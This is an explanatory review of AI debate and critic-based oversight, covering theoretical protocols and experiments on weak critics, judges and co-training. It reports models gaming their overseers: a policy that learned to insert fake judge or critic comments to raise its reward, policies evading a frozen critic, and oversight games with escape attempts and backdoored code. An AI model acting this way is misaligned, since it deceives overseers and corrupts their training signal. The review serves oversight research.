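The saving is very large, but a single debate still gives a poor label. At depth 3, the proof guarantees only that a correct answer always wins and a false one wins at most 63 times in 64. The guaranteed reward margin is therefore about 0.016, compared with 0.64 for the critic with a recall of 0.6 in the earlier example. A training program would need to run many debates per answer to get a useful signal.

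This protocol also improves on the 2025 one because its guarantee applies to each question separately instead of to an average, and because honest play is a dominant strategy, meaning that it is the best choice whatever the opponent does. The 2025 result relies on a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player (here the proposer) commits to a strategy and the other then finds the best response. A critic that beats the current policy may therefore fail against a later one, so it has to keep training. Under Li and colleagues' rules, the critic could be a frozen model or a short program that solves the optimisation problem and draws a random number.

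### What the honest side must already know

The critic has little to do, so most of the work falls to the proposer. An honest proposer has to know the right answer to every sub-claim the critic might pick, at every level, so a correct hunch about the conclusion isn't enough. It also has to find a way of splitting the claim that leaves room for error. A policy that meets both demands may be stronger than one that merely answers correctly.

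Someone must also check that the sub-claims decide the original claim. The proof assumes that all sides agree in advance on how the answers combine and that a person can easily verify each split. But if a field has 300 relevant papers, the proposer could list only the 99 that support its claim. Every sub-claim about those 99 could be true, so random checks would find nothing wrong. Noticing the missing 201 takes knowledge of the field, which the critic needs if the judge lacks it.

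In all of these models, a statement at the bottom level is true if the human judge accepts it, so a mistake that people make consistently counts as true. Inconsistent mistakes also cause trouble. If slips by the proposer or the judge make correct answers lose 1% of their debates, then at depth 3 a rule that rejects an answer after any loss in 191 debates would reject about 85% of correct answers. A training program could compare loss rates instead, but telling a 1% rate from a slightly higher one would take more debates.

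Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it learns about human judgement only by asking one question at a time. Any such protocol needs a number of questions proportional to ρᵈ, even if the critic is honest and helps the judge. A model that has read thousands of papers can often guess which ones are unreliable before it checks them. The proof's black-box assumption excludes such guesses, so the result doesn't show that a smarter critic adds nothing.

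Suppose a critic moves towards the false claim with probability 0.8 at each level instead of 0.25. At depth 3 it then catches a false answer in about half of all debates, so five debates give it a 95% chance of catching the answer at least once, compared with 191 for the random critic. A less capable critic can compensate with more debates, but the number it needs rises steeply with depth.

If an argument is robust enough, it can be checked without a critic. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, construct protocols in which a single AI system convinces a much weaker checker. According to Li and colleagues, these protocols work when the result survives errors in a small share of the human judgements, or when the judgements follow a simple algebraic pattern. They also need a complete description of the computation in advance, unlike debates that split claims as they go. Where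 the conditions hold, the robustness of the argument keeps the label correct, and the opponent's strength hardly matters.

### Finding the strategy by training

A proof that an honest critic can win doesn't show that training will produce one. This gap is widest for the protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025). They construct the winning critic by repeatedly correcting its estimates, but each correction requires the true answers to the sub-claims, which only exponential computation can supply. So a winning critic of limited size exists, but nobody can run the procedure that constructs it. A real critic would have to learn from the rewards it gets in debates. They recommend updating the critic several times for each update to the proposer, so that the proposer always learns against something close to the best response.

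*Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studies how a debater can learn to choose among all possible statements, of which there are 2¹⁰⁰ even if each is only 100 bits long. Each player gets an oracle that instantly finds the best reply to everything the opponent has done so far. This isn't enough in general, since earlier work shows that an efficient learner with such an oracle may still need on the order of 2⁵⁰ rounds, about 10¹⁵, to do nearly as well as the best fixed choice. If the oracle adds random noise to the payoffs before choosing, about 7,000 rounds, up to a constant factor, bring the average shortfall below 0.1. The noise stops the player from swinging between extreme replies that an opponent can anticipate.

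A language model is a poor substitute for either oracle. It samples a few replies and learns from the ones that win, so if it never samples the critique that exposes a flaw, it can't learn to make that critique. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) therefore requires evidence that training has explored enough and come close to an equilibrium.

### Do the theorems permit weaker debaters?

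Neither the doubly-efficient protocol nor the 2026 protocol requires a critic that can solve the problems the policy solves. Similarly, an auditor can catch a fraudulent company by sampling its invoices without knowing how to run the business.

However, each result allows a weaker critic only under a condition that the policy's answers may not meet. The doubly-efficient protocol requires the policy to write out every step and the critic to judge each one as a careful person would. A policy that has become more capable than its critic will tend to write steps that the critic can't assess. The 2026 protocol requires the argument to tolerate errors, but many of the answers that developers most want to check don't tolerate them. A program can fail because of one line, and a proof can fail because of one missing case, like the unattainable minimum in the inequality problem.

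For those answers, the protocol would reject correct work as too sensitive. Raising the limit on ρ to accept it would make random checks nearly useless. In a 100-step proof, one random check has a 1% chance of finding a single wrong step, while a critic that understands the proof may find it immediately.

The experiments with mathematics problems described so far come closest to the doubly-efficient protocol, because the policy writes a full solution and the critic points to a step. But the solutions skip steps, and the policy doesn't have to break a large step into smaller ones when the critic can't follow it. The theorem's guarantee therefore doesn't apply, and whether a weaker critic can cope depends on how well it understands what the policy wrote.

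## With fixed models, how much does the critic's ability matter?

Experimenters can test a weaker critic by having some already trained models write answers and others criticise them, then comparing the criticism with an answer key or careful human review. No model trains during the test, so the writer can't learn where its critic is weak, but the experimenter can choose the strength of every role. Most experimenters have varied the judge and used the same model as writer and critic, so there is less direct evidence on weak critics than you might expect from the number of debate experiments.

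### Better writers are harder to criticise

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained five language models of differing capability to summarise one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story, and to point out flaws in such summaries. Each model learned both tasks in one set of weights, so it had the same knowledge when critiquing as when writing.

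Human labellers found nothing to criticise in fewer than 15% of the weakest models' summaries and in more than 30% of the strongest models'. The researchers then paired critics and writers of different strengths, counting only summaries in which a labeller had found a flaw. Stronger writers were harder to criticise and stronger critics wrote helpful critiques more often, so a weak critic reviewing a strong writer was at a disadvantage on both counts. When each model reviewed its own summaries, so that both roles improved together, the critic's improvement outweighed the writer's.

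Saunders and colleagues saw no strong reason to think the trend was fundamental, and did not know whether it would hold after reinforcement learning on both roles. The trend was less clear on four artificial tasks, including adding six-digit numbers and alphabetising words. Their training data also contained more critiques of strong models' summaries than of weak ones', though they thought this had a minor effect.

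They also asked whether a model can explain every flaw it notices, which required measuring three abilities on one scale. They measured generation by the average quality of a single answer. For discrimination, the model wrote two answers and kept the one it rated less likely to contain a flaw. For critiquing, the model wrote two answers and a critique of each, and the researchers kept the answer whose critique a person found less damaging. The better the model was at discrimination or critiquing, the better the answer that was kept. The scale has a narrow range, because even a perfect choice between two answers beats a fresh single answer only 75% of the time.

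Choosing outputs by either discrimination or critiquing improved on generation wherever the models could do the task at all. On summaries, discrimination beat critiquing by about the same amount at every model size, so larger models were no closer to putting everything they could detect into words. On addition and reading-comprehension questions, critiquing did better. Part of the gap on summaries may arise because a model recognises the style of a labeller whose summaries tend to be poor, and marks a summary down without having seen anything wrong in it.

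The critiques did help people find flaws. Labellers wrote deliberately misleading summaries, each with a flaw chosen to be hard to spot, and other labellers looked for it. They found it 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time when they could read eight critiques from the strongest model. The share of their criticisms judged valid barely changed, at 71% with help and 73% without. However, people could check these summaries in about ten minutes, so they had little need for an assistant.

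### Five debaters and their judges

Later experiments mostly measure whether a critic's advantage over the judge leads to better labels. Elasky and colleagues tested five pairs of models on 976 competitive-programming problems, with solutions checked by hidden tests, and on 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. In each puzzle, the solver infers a rule from a few coloured grids and must produce the exact output grid for a new one.

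They scored the judge, like the critic, with macro-F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for correct and wrong answers. The F1 for wrong answers is 2h/(2h + m + s), where h is the number of wrong answers the judge rejects, m is the number of wrong answers it approves, and s is the number of correct answers it rejects. The F1 for correct answers is calculated the same way, with the two classes swapped. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are correct. A judge that approves everything is 70% accurate, but its F1 for wrong answers is 0 and its macro-F1 is 0.41. A judge that approves 65 of the 70 correct answers and rejects 20 of the 30 wrong ones has an F1 of 0.90 for correct answers and 0.73 for wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.81.

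The table shows how many problems each model solved alone, and how many points of macro-F1 the judge gained when debate replaced consultancy.

| Task | Debater (solved alone) | Judge (solved alone) | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +14.0 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | +1.4 |
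| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 |

The two small differences may be due to chance, though the experiment could have missed a true gain of three to five points. The gain in the first row also depends on the judge's instructions. With a shorter prompt, it fell to 7.3 points, which Elasky and colleagues treat as the safer estimate.

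The pairs that gained from debate differed from those that didn't in the critic's lead over the judge. In the three that gained, the critic was better at telling correct answers from wrong ones than the judge was when reading the answer alone. In the other two, the critic was slightly worse than the judge (gpt-oss) or led by only 0.7 points (Qwen3.5-35B). The debater's lead in solve rate did not predict which pairs gained. Qwen3.5-122B solved 8.5 points more than its judge and debate helped, while Qwen3.5-35B solved 13.2 points more than its judge and debate made no difference. All five debaters were better at checking answers than at solving problems, so that did not separate the pairs either.

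The judges also differed in how often they checked the answer themselves. In the pairs that gained, the judge showed signs of doing so in 78% to 100% of its correct verdicts, with or without a critic. In the other two pairs, checking fell sharply once there was a critic. Qwen3-4B's rate fell from 61% to 25% when it read the critic's opening statement along with the answer, and gpt-oss-20B's fell similarly. These judges reported the critic's claims without testing them.

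Both conditions held in three pairs and both failed in the other two, so the experiment can't show whether either would be enough alone. There were also only five pairs, and both puzzle pairs are among the three that gained, so something about the puzzles could explain the gains.

Most of the improvement came from rejecting wrong answers. In the three successful pairs, F1 rose by 21 to 25 points for wrong answers and by 4 to 7 points for correct ones. Unusually, Opus 4.5 improved by accepting more correct answers. Without the critic, it tended to reject puzzle solutions that it could not have found itself. With the critic's opening statement, its acceptance rate rose by 33 points for correct answers and 8.5 points for wrong ones, so the reward margin grew by about 0.25.

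One model played both proposer and critic in every pair, so the critic always had the same solving ability as the policy. Elasky and colleagues did not test a weaker critic.

### The critic sets the ceiling

Some of their additional runs are still relevant to weaker critics. The researchers gave the programming debates from the first pair to a different judge, or to the same judge with a different prompt. The table gives the judge's macro-F1.

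| Judge and prompt | Answer only | Answer and critic's opening statement |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B, original | 0.661 | 0.846 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, shorter | 0.746 | 0.847 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, original | 0.801 | 0.847 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, shorter | 0.788 | 0.846 |

The judge's score varies by 14 points without a critic but hardly changes with one. In all three successful pairs, the judge's score with the critic was within about three points of the critic's own. This suggests that a judge that checks the critic's claims ends up about as accurate as the critic and inherits its errors. If so, a weaker critic should produce proportionally worse labels, until it is no better than the judge and debate adds nothing. This is an extrapolation, because all four rows used the same critic.

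Even when the judge and critic are the same model, as in the last two rows, the critic adds about five points, so a second reading by an equally capable model has some value. A second consultant gave the larger Qwen judge no detectable gain and lowered the smaller one's score by 5.6 points, so the critic's benefit came from its scrutiny and not merely from the extra text.

The answer-only column is also a rough test of weaker checkers, since the judge there is a smaller model examining a larger model's work. The earlier figures imply that Qwen3.5-35B rejected only half as many of Qwen3.5-122B's flawed programs as Qwen3.5-122B itself did. But gpt-oss-20B rejected more of gpt-oss-120B's flawed programs than gpt-oss-120B itself did. Both small models wrongly rejected only about 6% of correct programs. On Qwen3.5-35B's programs, Qwen3-4B's macro-F1 was within a point of Qwen3.5-35B's own, although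 Qwen3-4B's solve rate was 13 points lower.

So a weaker programmer can check programs as well as a stronger one, at least in two of the three cases. It is unclear why the Qwen3.5 family differs from the others. The comparison also favors the small models, because a judge only has to reject the program, while a critic has to name the flaw, and some of the rejections may have had bad reasons. It also compares small checkers with large critics on only one writer's answers, so it doesn't show what happens as the writer improves. *Variation in Verification* paired each of 15 writers with each of 15 checkers and found that wrong answers from strong writers were much harder to reject than those from weak ones.

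### Rating the overseer and the overseen

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to turn the gap between two models into a predicted success rate. They used Elo ratings, which come from chess. In each of four games, one model (the Guard) oversees another (the Houdini) that tries to get past it. Every model plays both roles against the others and gets a rating for each role. If the Guard's rating is G and the Houdini's is H, the Guard should win with probability

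1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Equal ratings give the Guard 50%, a deficit of 100 points gives 36%, 200 gives 24% and 400 gives 9%.

The researchers next related these game ratings to general capability, using ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. They expected game rating to rise with general ability in a straight line, with a flat stretch at each end. Below some level of ability a player cannot play at all, like a toddler at chess, and above another level more ability doesn't help, like an expert at noughts and crosses. Between those levels, the slope is the number of game rating points gained for each point of general ability.

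In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a hidden opponent. In Wargames, an AI tries to escape from a fictional company while a monitor tries to stop it, and a third model narrates what happens. In Backdoor Code, the Houdini edits a program so that it passes its tests but fails on one secret input, and the Guard reviews the code. In Debate, the judge is the Guard and the debaters are the Houdinis.

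Engels and colleagues used the fitted lines to estimate the chance of successful oversight when the overseen system is 400 general points stronger than its overseer. They got 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code, 9.4% for Wargames and 51.7% for Debate, and the rates fall further as the gap grows. Debate's rate is higher only because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time, so at 51.7% the judge does barely better than chance.

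The estimates also extrapolate beyond the data. The models in the experiments scored between 1103 and 1377 on the general scale, a span of 274 points, so no match had a gap of 400. Most of the models date from 2024 or earlier.

The percentages already assume the best use of nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks one slightly stronger than itself, which then checks the next. Suppose a target and its overseer have the same game rating although the target is 400 points more capable, and each point of general ability adds one point of game rating in both roles. A direct match succeeds 50% of the time. With one model halfway between them, each of the two matches has a 76% chance of success, so both succeed 58% of the time. With three matches, the chance that all succeed falls to 56%. If a Houdini has the advantage over a Guard of equal ability, extra steps only add chances to fail.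 A developer who replaces a frozen critic with a series of stronger ones faces the same trade-off between easier steps and more chances to fail.

Of the four games, Backdoor Code is the most like a critic reading a policy's work. Stronger Houdinis did better, but only because they more often produced a backdoor that worked. Working backdoors from stronger models were no more likely to get past the Guard than those from weaker models, and the Guard's ability made little difference. Even the strongest Houdinis succeeded barely more than 50% of the time against the weakest Guards.

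This is encouraging for weak critics, but the evidence is narrow. Engels and colleagues note that the backdoors were often obvious to people and much simpler than real attacks. The rules also don't penalise false alarms, so a Guard that flagged every program would never lose. And the models received a prompt to hide a flaw but no training in hiding one.

### Stronger debaters and different judges

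In debate, both debaters usually get stronger together. *Debating with more persuasive LLMs leads to more truthful answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions about stories that the debaters could read and the judge could not. Stronger debaters helped weaker judges answer more accurately, as did optimising the debaters for persuasiveness. A debater who can quote the story gives the judge evidence it lacks, and Elasky and colleagues point out that this advantage shrinks when the judge can read the text too.

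*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel et al., 2024) extended the comparison to mathematics, programming, logic and images. When the debaters had no private information, debate did not consistently beat a judge who answered the question directly. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) found that training debaters against themselves raised the judge's accuracy. None of these results isolates the effect of the critic's ability, because stronger debaters also faced stronger opponents.

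Engels and colleagues found that on three of four question sets, the judge's rating in debates rose with its general ability, while the debaters' rating stayed flat. The researchers had expected the two sides to cancel out, since two debaters compete over the same judge and only one has the truth on its side. Each set had only 20 questions.

The kind of judge may matter too. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) compared people with models as judges. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, about ten technologies that few people know well. In one pair, about American policy on supersonic flight in the 1970s, the true statement is that the government restricted an existing market, and the false one is that it funded exploratory research. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides. Judges chose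 a statement before and after reading the debate, and the researchers arranged for about half of them to start with a mistaken belief about the technology.

Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single consultant, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be chance. Among model judges, which were tested without an assigned prior belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop just short of conventional statistical significance. Opus 4.5 outperformed all of these judges on general benchmarks, so a lead over the judge did not guarantee better verdicts.

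The title overstates how useful the human result is for training. When a judge must pick one of two statements, the reward margin is twice the judge's accuracy, minus one. After the debate, that margin is about 0.15 for the human judges and 0.58 for Claude Sonnet 4, even though Sonnet's accuracy fell. The models probably knew many of the facts beforehand, and the comparison could come out differently on questions that neither people nor models can answer.

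Using more judges partly made up for the weakness of individual human judges. Weighted voting raised human accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, but no voting or discussion method significantly improved groups of model judges.

### Training a critic on planted errors

If a critic starts out weaker than the writer, a developer can train it specifically to find flaws. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, did this at OpenAI with models from the GPT-4 family. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and described each bug as if they had found it in a code review. They then ranked several critiques of the altered program. The researchers used these rankings to train a reward model, which predicts how highly a person would rate a critique, and then used reinforcement learning against that model to train the critic, CriticGPT.

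A person ranking critiques to train a critic may not know what is wrong with an ordinary program, and may reward a critique for sounding expert. When the program has a planted bug, the person knows at least one thing the critique should mention. Critics trained only on unaltered programs did much worse in the researchers' automated tests, on both planted and natural bugs.

To keep the bugs subtle, contractors checked each one against an existing critic and aimed for bugs that the critic missed in at least one of three attempts. A bug that the critic catches 90% of the time has a 27% chance of meeting this standard, compared with 88% for a bug that it catches half the time.

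CriticGPT missed planted bugs much less often than ChatGPT prompted to act as a critic. Larger models, pre-trained with more computation, also missed fewer bugs, but by a rough extrapolation ChatGPT would have needed about 30 times as much pre-training computation to match CriticGPT. Specialised training can therefore make up for a large difference in size if the larger model doesn't get the same training.

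It is less certain that training can make up for the gap between a weak critic and a strong policy. CriticGPT and ChatGPT started from the same checkpoint (a saved copy of a model partway through its development), so the main critic did not come from a weaker base model than the writer. The bugs that human contractors wrote also differ from a model's own mistakes. On mistakes that ChatGPT had made itself and a labeller had already caught, reinforcement learning alone could leave the critic less thorough than prompted ChatGPT, because the critic had become more careful about false alarms and reported fewer problems.

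Contractors with a median of five years' experience in Python spent about 50 minutes on each review and still caught far fewer planted bugs than either model. On naturally occurring errors, raters preferred a model's critique to a human's 63% of the time. But the contractors invented fewer bugs and complained less about trivia. Contractors working from CriticGPT's draft caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone, with fewer false alarms.

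In another test, the critic reviewed ChatGPT training examples, mostly unrelated to code, that a labeller had rated "flawless". Where it reported a problem, people who read its critique lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Second labellers without a critique did so for 6% of flawless-rated answers. Some of the difference may come from labellers being persuaded by confident but false objections.

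### More attempts and better tools

A weaker critic can also make more attempts. McAleese and colleagues made CriticGPT quote a passage of the program and comment on it, sampled four versions, kept the two that the reward model scored highest, and repeated this for four rounds. This produced 28 candidate critiques. They then chose the one with the highest total of its score and a bonus for each passage it commented on. With a larger bonus, the chosen critiques caught more bugs but also reported more spurious ones. The researchers did not know which balance would train the best policy, because testing each setting would have required a full training run.

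Repeated attempts make a critic more likely to find a flaw, but also more likely to raise a false objection. A critic with a 20% chance of finding a flaw on each independent attempt has an 89% chance of finding it at least once in ten attempts. If each attempt also has a 5% chance of raising a false objection to a correct answer, ten attempts have a 40% chance of raising at least one, and someone has to sort the true objections from the false.

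Repeated attempts by one model aren't independent. Suppose the critic can never see half of the flaws and finds each of the others 40% of the time. It finds 20% of flaws per attempt on average, but ten attempts bring its recall only to about 50%. A thousand would bring it no higher, because extra computation helps only with flaws that the critic sometimes finds.

Tools can help critics find some of the remaining errors. The critics in these experiments worked from text alone, which limited them even on simple programs. In the earlier debate over a program that failed on an input of 0, running the program on that input would have settled the matter, and running a program takes much less ability than writing it. A critic that can run tests could be far weaker than the policy and still catch any bug that its inputs trigger.

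The critic still has to choose the inputs and know what the right output would be. McAleese's contractors could run code and look up documentation, but they missed more bugs than the models did, partly because they wrote shorter reviews and sometimes did not know the libraries involved. Ready-made tests also contain errors. An automated review by Elasky and colleagues found problems with the specification or the tests in 646 of the 1,140 programming tasks in BigCodeBench. One task requires a value for every day in a date range, including both ends, but its test passes only if the program returns nine values for 1 to 10 January, rather than ten. A critic that relied on that test would report a real test failure in a correct program, and a judge that reran the test would believe the report.

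## What happens when the policy keeps training and the critic does not?

As the policy trains, the flaws its critic tends to miss become more common. A critic that trains too can learn to look for those flaws, but it can also learn to fool the judge. Kenton and colleagues concluded from their training runs that updating the critic is essential. But Arcadia Alignment, which used best-of-n selection instead of training, found that an unoptimised critic did about as well as an optimised one.

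### Training one model in both roles

Kenton and colleagues trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model in both roles and used the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The problems were similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong secondary-school students. They used half of the problems for training and the other half to measure accuracy. They compared debate with a judge-alone baseline and with a run in which a program rewarded answers that matched the answer key, which gives a rough upper limit.

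| Source of the reward | Runs | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge after a debate | 4 | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 1 | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key, but that is only 2.1 percentage points. The results after the peak matter more in practice. With the judge alone, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. The policy learned to insert comments written as if by the judge or the critic. About 90% of its answers contained them when training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's written verdicts shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

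With debate, accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training and stayed there. The policy still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed, but it did not pick up the baseline's other tricks. A developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so keeping accuracy at its peak is a benefit beyond the two extra points.

Another measure, the Matthews correlation coefficient, shows how well the judge's verdicts match the answer key. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 when the verdicts are unrelated to the truth. For the hypothetical judge in the earlier worked example, it would be about 0.45 without a critic and 0.65 with one. In the experiment, it fell steadily in the judge-alone runs and held up much longer with debate.

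The difference in peak accuracy is less certain than it looks. Three of the four debate runs used different word limits for the critic, and the fourth used a prompt that told the critic to argue against every solution. Kenton and colleagues pooled the answers from around each run's peak and calculated a 99.87% probability that debate's peak was higher. The calculation treats every answer as independent, but the policy answered the same question several times, and most attempts at a hard question tend to fail. The researchers acknowledge that this makes the probability overconfident. Their figures imply a standard error of about 0.7 points for the difference. If the true standard error were twice that, the probability would be about 93%. Comparing the runs at their peaks may also favour debate slightly, because accuracy that stays near its peak has more chances to be measured as high by luck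 than accuracy that peaks and falls.

A more serious problem with the comparison over time is that the debating policy was under much less pressure to please the judge in the same number of steps. To keep joint training stable, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter of the baseline's, and only half of each batch trained the policy to write solutions. The three baseline runs differed only in their random seed, so they don't show how much judge hacking a lower learning rate would have prevented without a critic.

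### Checking whether one role falls behind

A policy's win rate against its own critic can stay flat when both improve at the same pace, so it doesn't show whether either is still learning. Kenton and colleagues tested this with cross-play, which means matching versions of the two roles from different points in training. In the run with a 100-word limit, they paired the policy at each point with the critic from the same point, from 5% of the run earlier, and from 5% later.

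Later versions of the policy won more often against a given critic until about 40% of the way through the run, and later versions of the critic won more often against a given policy until about 25%. After those points, neither side improved consistently, and there was no clear sign of the cycle that Irving and colleagues feared, in which each side forgets old skills and has to relearn them.

The critic apparently stopped improving first, so the policy may have pulled ahead between 25% and 40% of training, even though both roles used the same weights. Accuracy was still rising then, so a short lead did no visible harm. But cross-play only counts verdicts, so it can't distinguish a critic that bluffs better from one that finds more flaws. Versions only 5% of training apart may also be too similar to reveal a slow drift.

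In 2023, Anthropic measured the effect of a gap in strength between debaters. Two copies of a model based on the company's Claude 2 argued for opposite answers to a question about a long passage that the judge could not read. The debaters trained against each other while the judge trained on the true answers. When the debaters were equally strong, the judge's accuracy on new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7% over 50 training steps. A judge that saw no arguments stayed at about 67%.

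When the debaters came from different stages of training, the judge's accuracy depended heavily on whether the stronger one was arguing for the truth. This effect was smaller for the trained judge than for the untrained one, but still large. Each debater wrote a single statement without seeing its opponent's, so a weaker debater could not rebut specific claims. A critic that reads the answer first might do better against a stronger policy.

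### The case for training the critic

The claim that co-training is essential rests on one sentence about unpublished runs. Kenton and colleagues report that early runs with "frozen API critics performed similar or worse than RLAIF-A", and that the same was true of runs in which a debate could end in a draw. RLAIF-A is the judge-alone baseline, and an API critic is a model called through a provider's interface. The paper does not include accuracies, the number of runs or the names of the critics, so readers cannot tell whether the frozen critics were weaker than the policy from the start, or started ahead and lost their lead.

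"Similar or worse" also covers two different failures. A critic that adds nothing leaves the judge's accuracy unchanged, while one that makes labels worse must be misleading the judge. Besides being unable to keep up with the policy, a frozen critic never learns what this judge finds convincing or how to make a point within the word limit. Co-training could have helped just by teaching it these things.

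*RLAC* (2025) provides the missing figures, though for a different game. The policy and critic are separate models that start from the same base model. The critic names one likely flaw, such as a doubtful fact in a biography or an input on which a program may fail. An outside check then settles whether the flaw is real, by comparing the fact with Wikipedia or running the program. The critic earns the reward if it is right; otherwise the policy does. The critic gains nothing by bluffing, so comparing a frozen critic with a trained one tests skill at finding flaws.

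The table shows the average number of facts per biography when a small policy wrote eight-sentence biographies of people it had not seen in training.

| Critic | Correct facts | Wrong facts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 19.6 | 12.1 | 61.9% |
| Frozen | 17.8 | 3.8 | 82.5% |
| Co-trained | 21.6 | 4.8 | 81.7% |

The policy with the frozen critic had a slightly higher share of correct facts. It achieved this by writing less, and *RLAC* treats the result as superficial. Whether it is superficial depends on what the biographies are for. The policy with the co-trained critic included about 3.8 more correct facts and one more wrong one. Many readers would want the extra facts, but a reader who cares most about avoiding errors might prefer the shorter version.

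The critics' own success rates differ much more. By the end, only about one in five (19%) of the frozen critic's objections were right. About one fact in six in the final biographies was wrong, so the frozen critic did little better than picking facts at random. The co-trained critic's objections were right about two times in five, although its policy's biographies had a similar share of errors. The policy trained against the frozen critic had learned to avoid the mistakes that critic could spot, as expected from the earlier example with subtle flaws.

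The same happened with programs, but to a lesser degree. Over three rounds of training, the share of the frozen critic's tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9%, while the co-trained critic's share stayed above 39%. The policy solved 91.5% of test problems before training, 92.1% after training with the frozen critic and 93.3% after training with the co-trained one. These scores are consistent with HumanEval, a set of 164 short problems, where the difference between the two trained policies would be two problems.

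The frozen critic in these experiments was no larger than the policy and had no prior training as a critic. The results show that a policy can quickly outgrow such a critic, but not what would happen with a frozen critic that started out much more capable than the policy.

### An unoptimised critic that did just as well

Arcadia Alignment began with the pools of 50 solutions per question and 50 critiques per solution described earlier. Its method, nested best-of-n, works from the inside out:

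1. For each solution, it calculates the judge's expected score when the critic draws m critiques and uses the most damaging one.
2. It ranks the solutions by that score and calculates which ones the policy would pick as the best of n.
3. It calculates the chance that the picked solution is correct, using tests or an answer key that the judge never sees.

Suppose a solution has only three possible critiques, which lead the judge to score it 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. For an unoptimised critic, m = 1 and the solution's expected score is the average, 0.6. With m = 2, the lowest score comes up five times in nine and the expected score falls to about 0.47.

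The main experiment used 28 questions that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had solved in more than 5% and at most 60% of its attempts. They were programming problems, visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, and theorems to prove in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The judge, Qwen3.6-35B, answered "yes" or "no", and its probability of answering "yes" was the score.

Adding an unoptimised critic reduced judge hacking on the programming problems and the Lean proofs. Replacing it with a best-of-10 critic barely changed the policy's accuracy on any of the three kinds of task. The pattern was similar with other debaters and judges, and on 30 questions chosen at random from those that Sonnet 4.6 solved only some of the time. On programs and puzzles, the critic helped more than letting the policy write at greater length, but on Lean proofs the extra length helped more.

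This is weak evidence that the critic's optimisation doesn't matter. The confidence intervals are too wide to detect a small gain, and Arcadia Alignment says its results do not settle whether optimising the critic is useful, unnecessary or harmful. Generating the full set of solutions, critiques and rebuttals took about 52,500 model calls per question and cost about $500, which is why there were so few questions. Arcadia also saved money by having the debaters work without private reasoning. A critic would often claim several flaws, withdraw them, and only then find a real one, by which time the judge had reason to distrust it.

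The averages don't show that results varied between questions. Optimising the critic helped on five of the ten programming problems, because the best critiques identified an input that made the program fail. On another problem no critique did this, and optimisation made the labels worse.

In one of the problems where it helped, a token moves at random on a tree with N arms of M points each, starting from the centre. The program must calculate the average number of moves the token needs to visit every point. The policy had guessed a formula that fitted the sample in the question. An ordinary critique tried N = 2 and M = 1, calculated that the right answer was 6, and concluded that the formula was "accidentally" right. The judge gave the solution 0.59. A stronger critique tried the same input, calculated 4, and pointed out that the formula gives 6. The judge's score dropped to zero.

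Both critiques miscalculated. The first move reaches one of the two end points, and reaching the other takes four more moves on average, so the right answer is 5. The formula is wrong and the label improved, but selection had favoured the critique whose arithmetic error happened to give a different answer from the formula. If the policy's program had been correct, the same error would have produced a convincing false objection.

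### What could explain the difference

The two groups tested different kinds of unoptimised critic. In Arcadia Alignment's experiment, when m is 1, each solution's score is its average over 50 critiques. In the training runs by Kenton and colleagues, each solution received a single critique. Suppose a critic exposes a flaw in a certain wrong answer 20% of the time, and the judge scores that answer 0.1 when it sees the flaw and 0.9 when it doesn't, but always scores a correct answer 0.8. The wrong answer then beats the correct one 80% of the time with one critique each, but only about 10% of the time when scores are averaged over 50 critiques.

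A follow-up comment on Arcadia Alignment's post supports this explanation. It separates the benefit of averaging over more critiques from the benefit of choosing the most damaging one. Averaging had a large effect, and choosing the most damaging critique had almost none, except on programming problems with a rebuttal. But averaging can't explain everything, because random variation between single critiques also partly averages out over thousands of training updates. Fewer critiques per answer should therefore mainly make learning slower and noisier.

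Training also applies far more optimization pressure than best-of-n. Suppose one answer in 10,000 contains a trick that fools both the critic and the judge. A pool of 50 answers has a 0.5% chance of containing it. A training run that samples 1,000 answers per step will come across it about once every ten steps, and each time the reward will make the trick more common. Best-of-10 was enough to produce judge hacking when the judge worked alone, but a frozen critic may fail only under stronger optimization than best-of-n applies.

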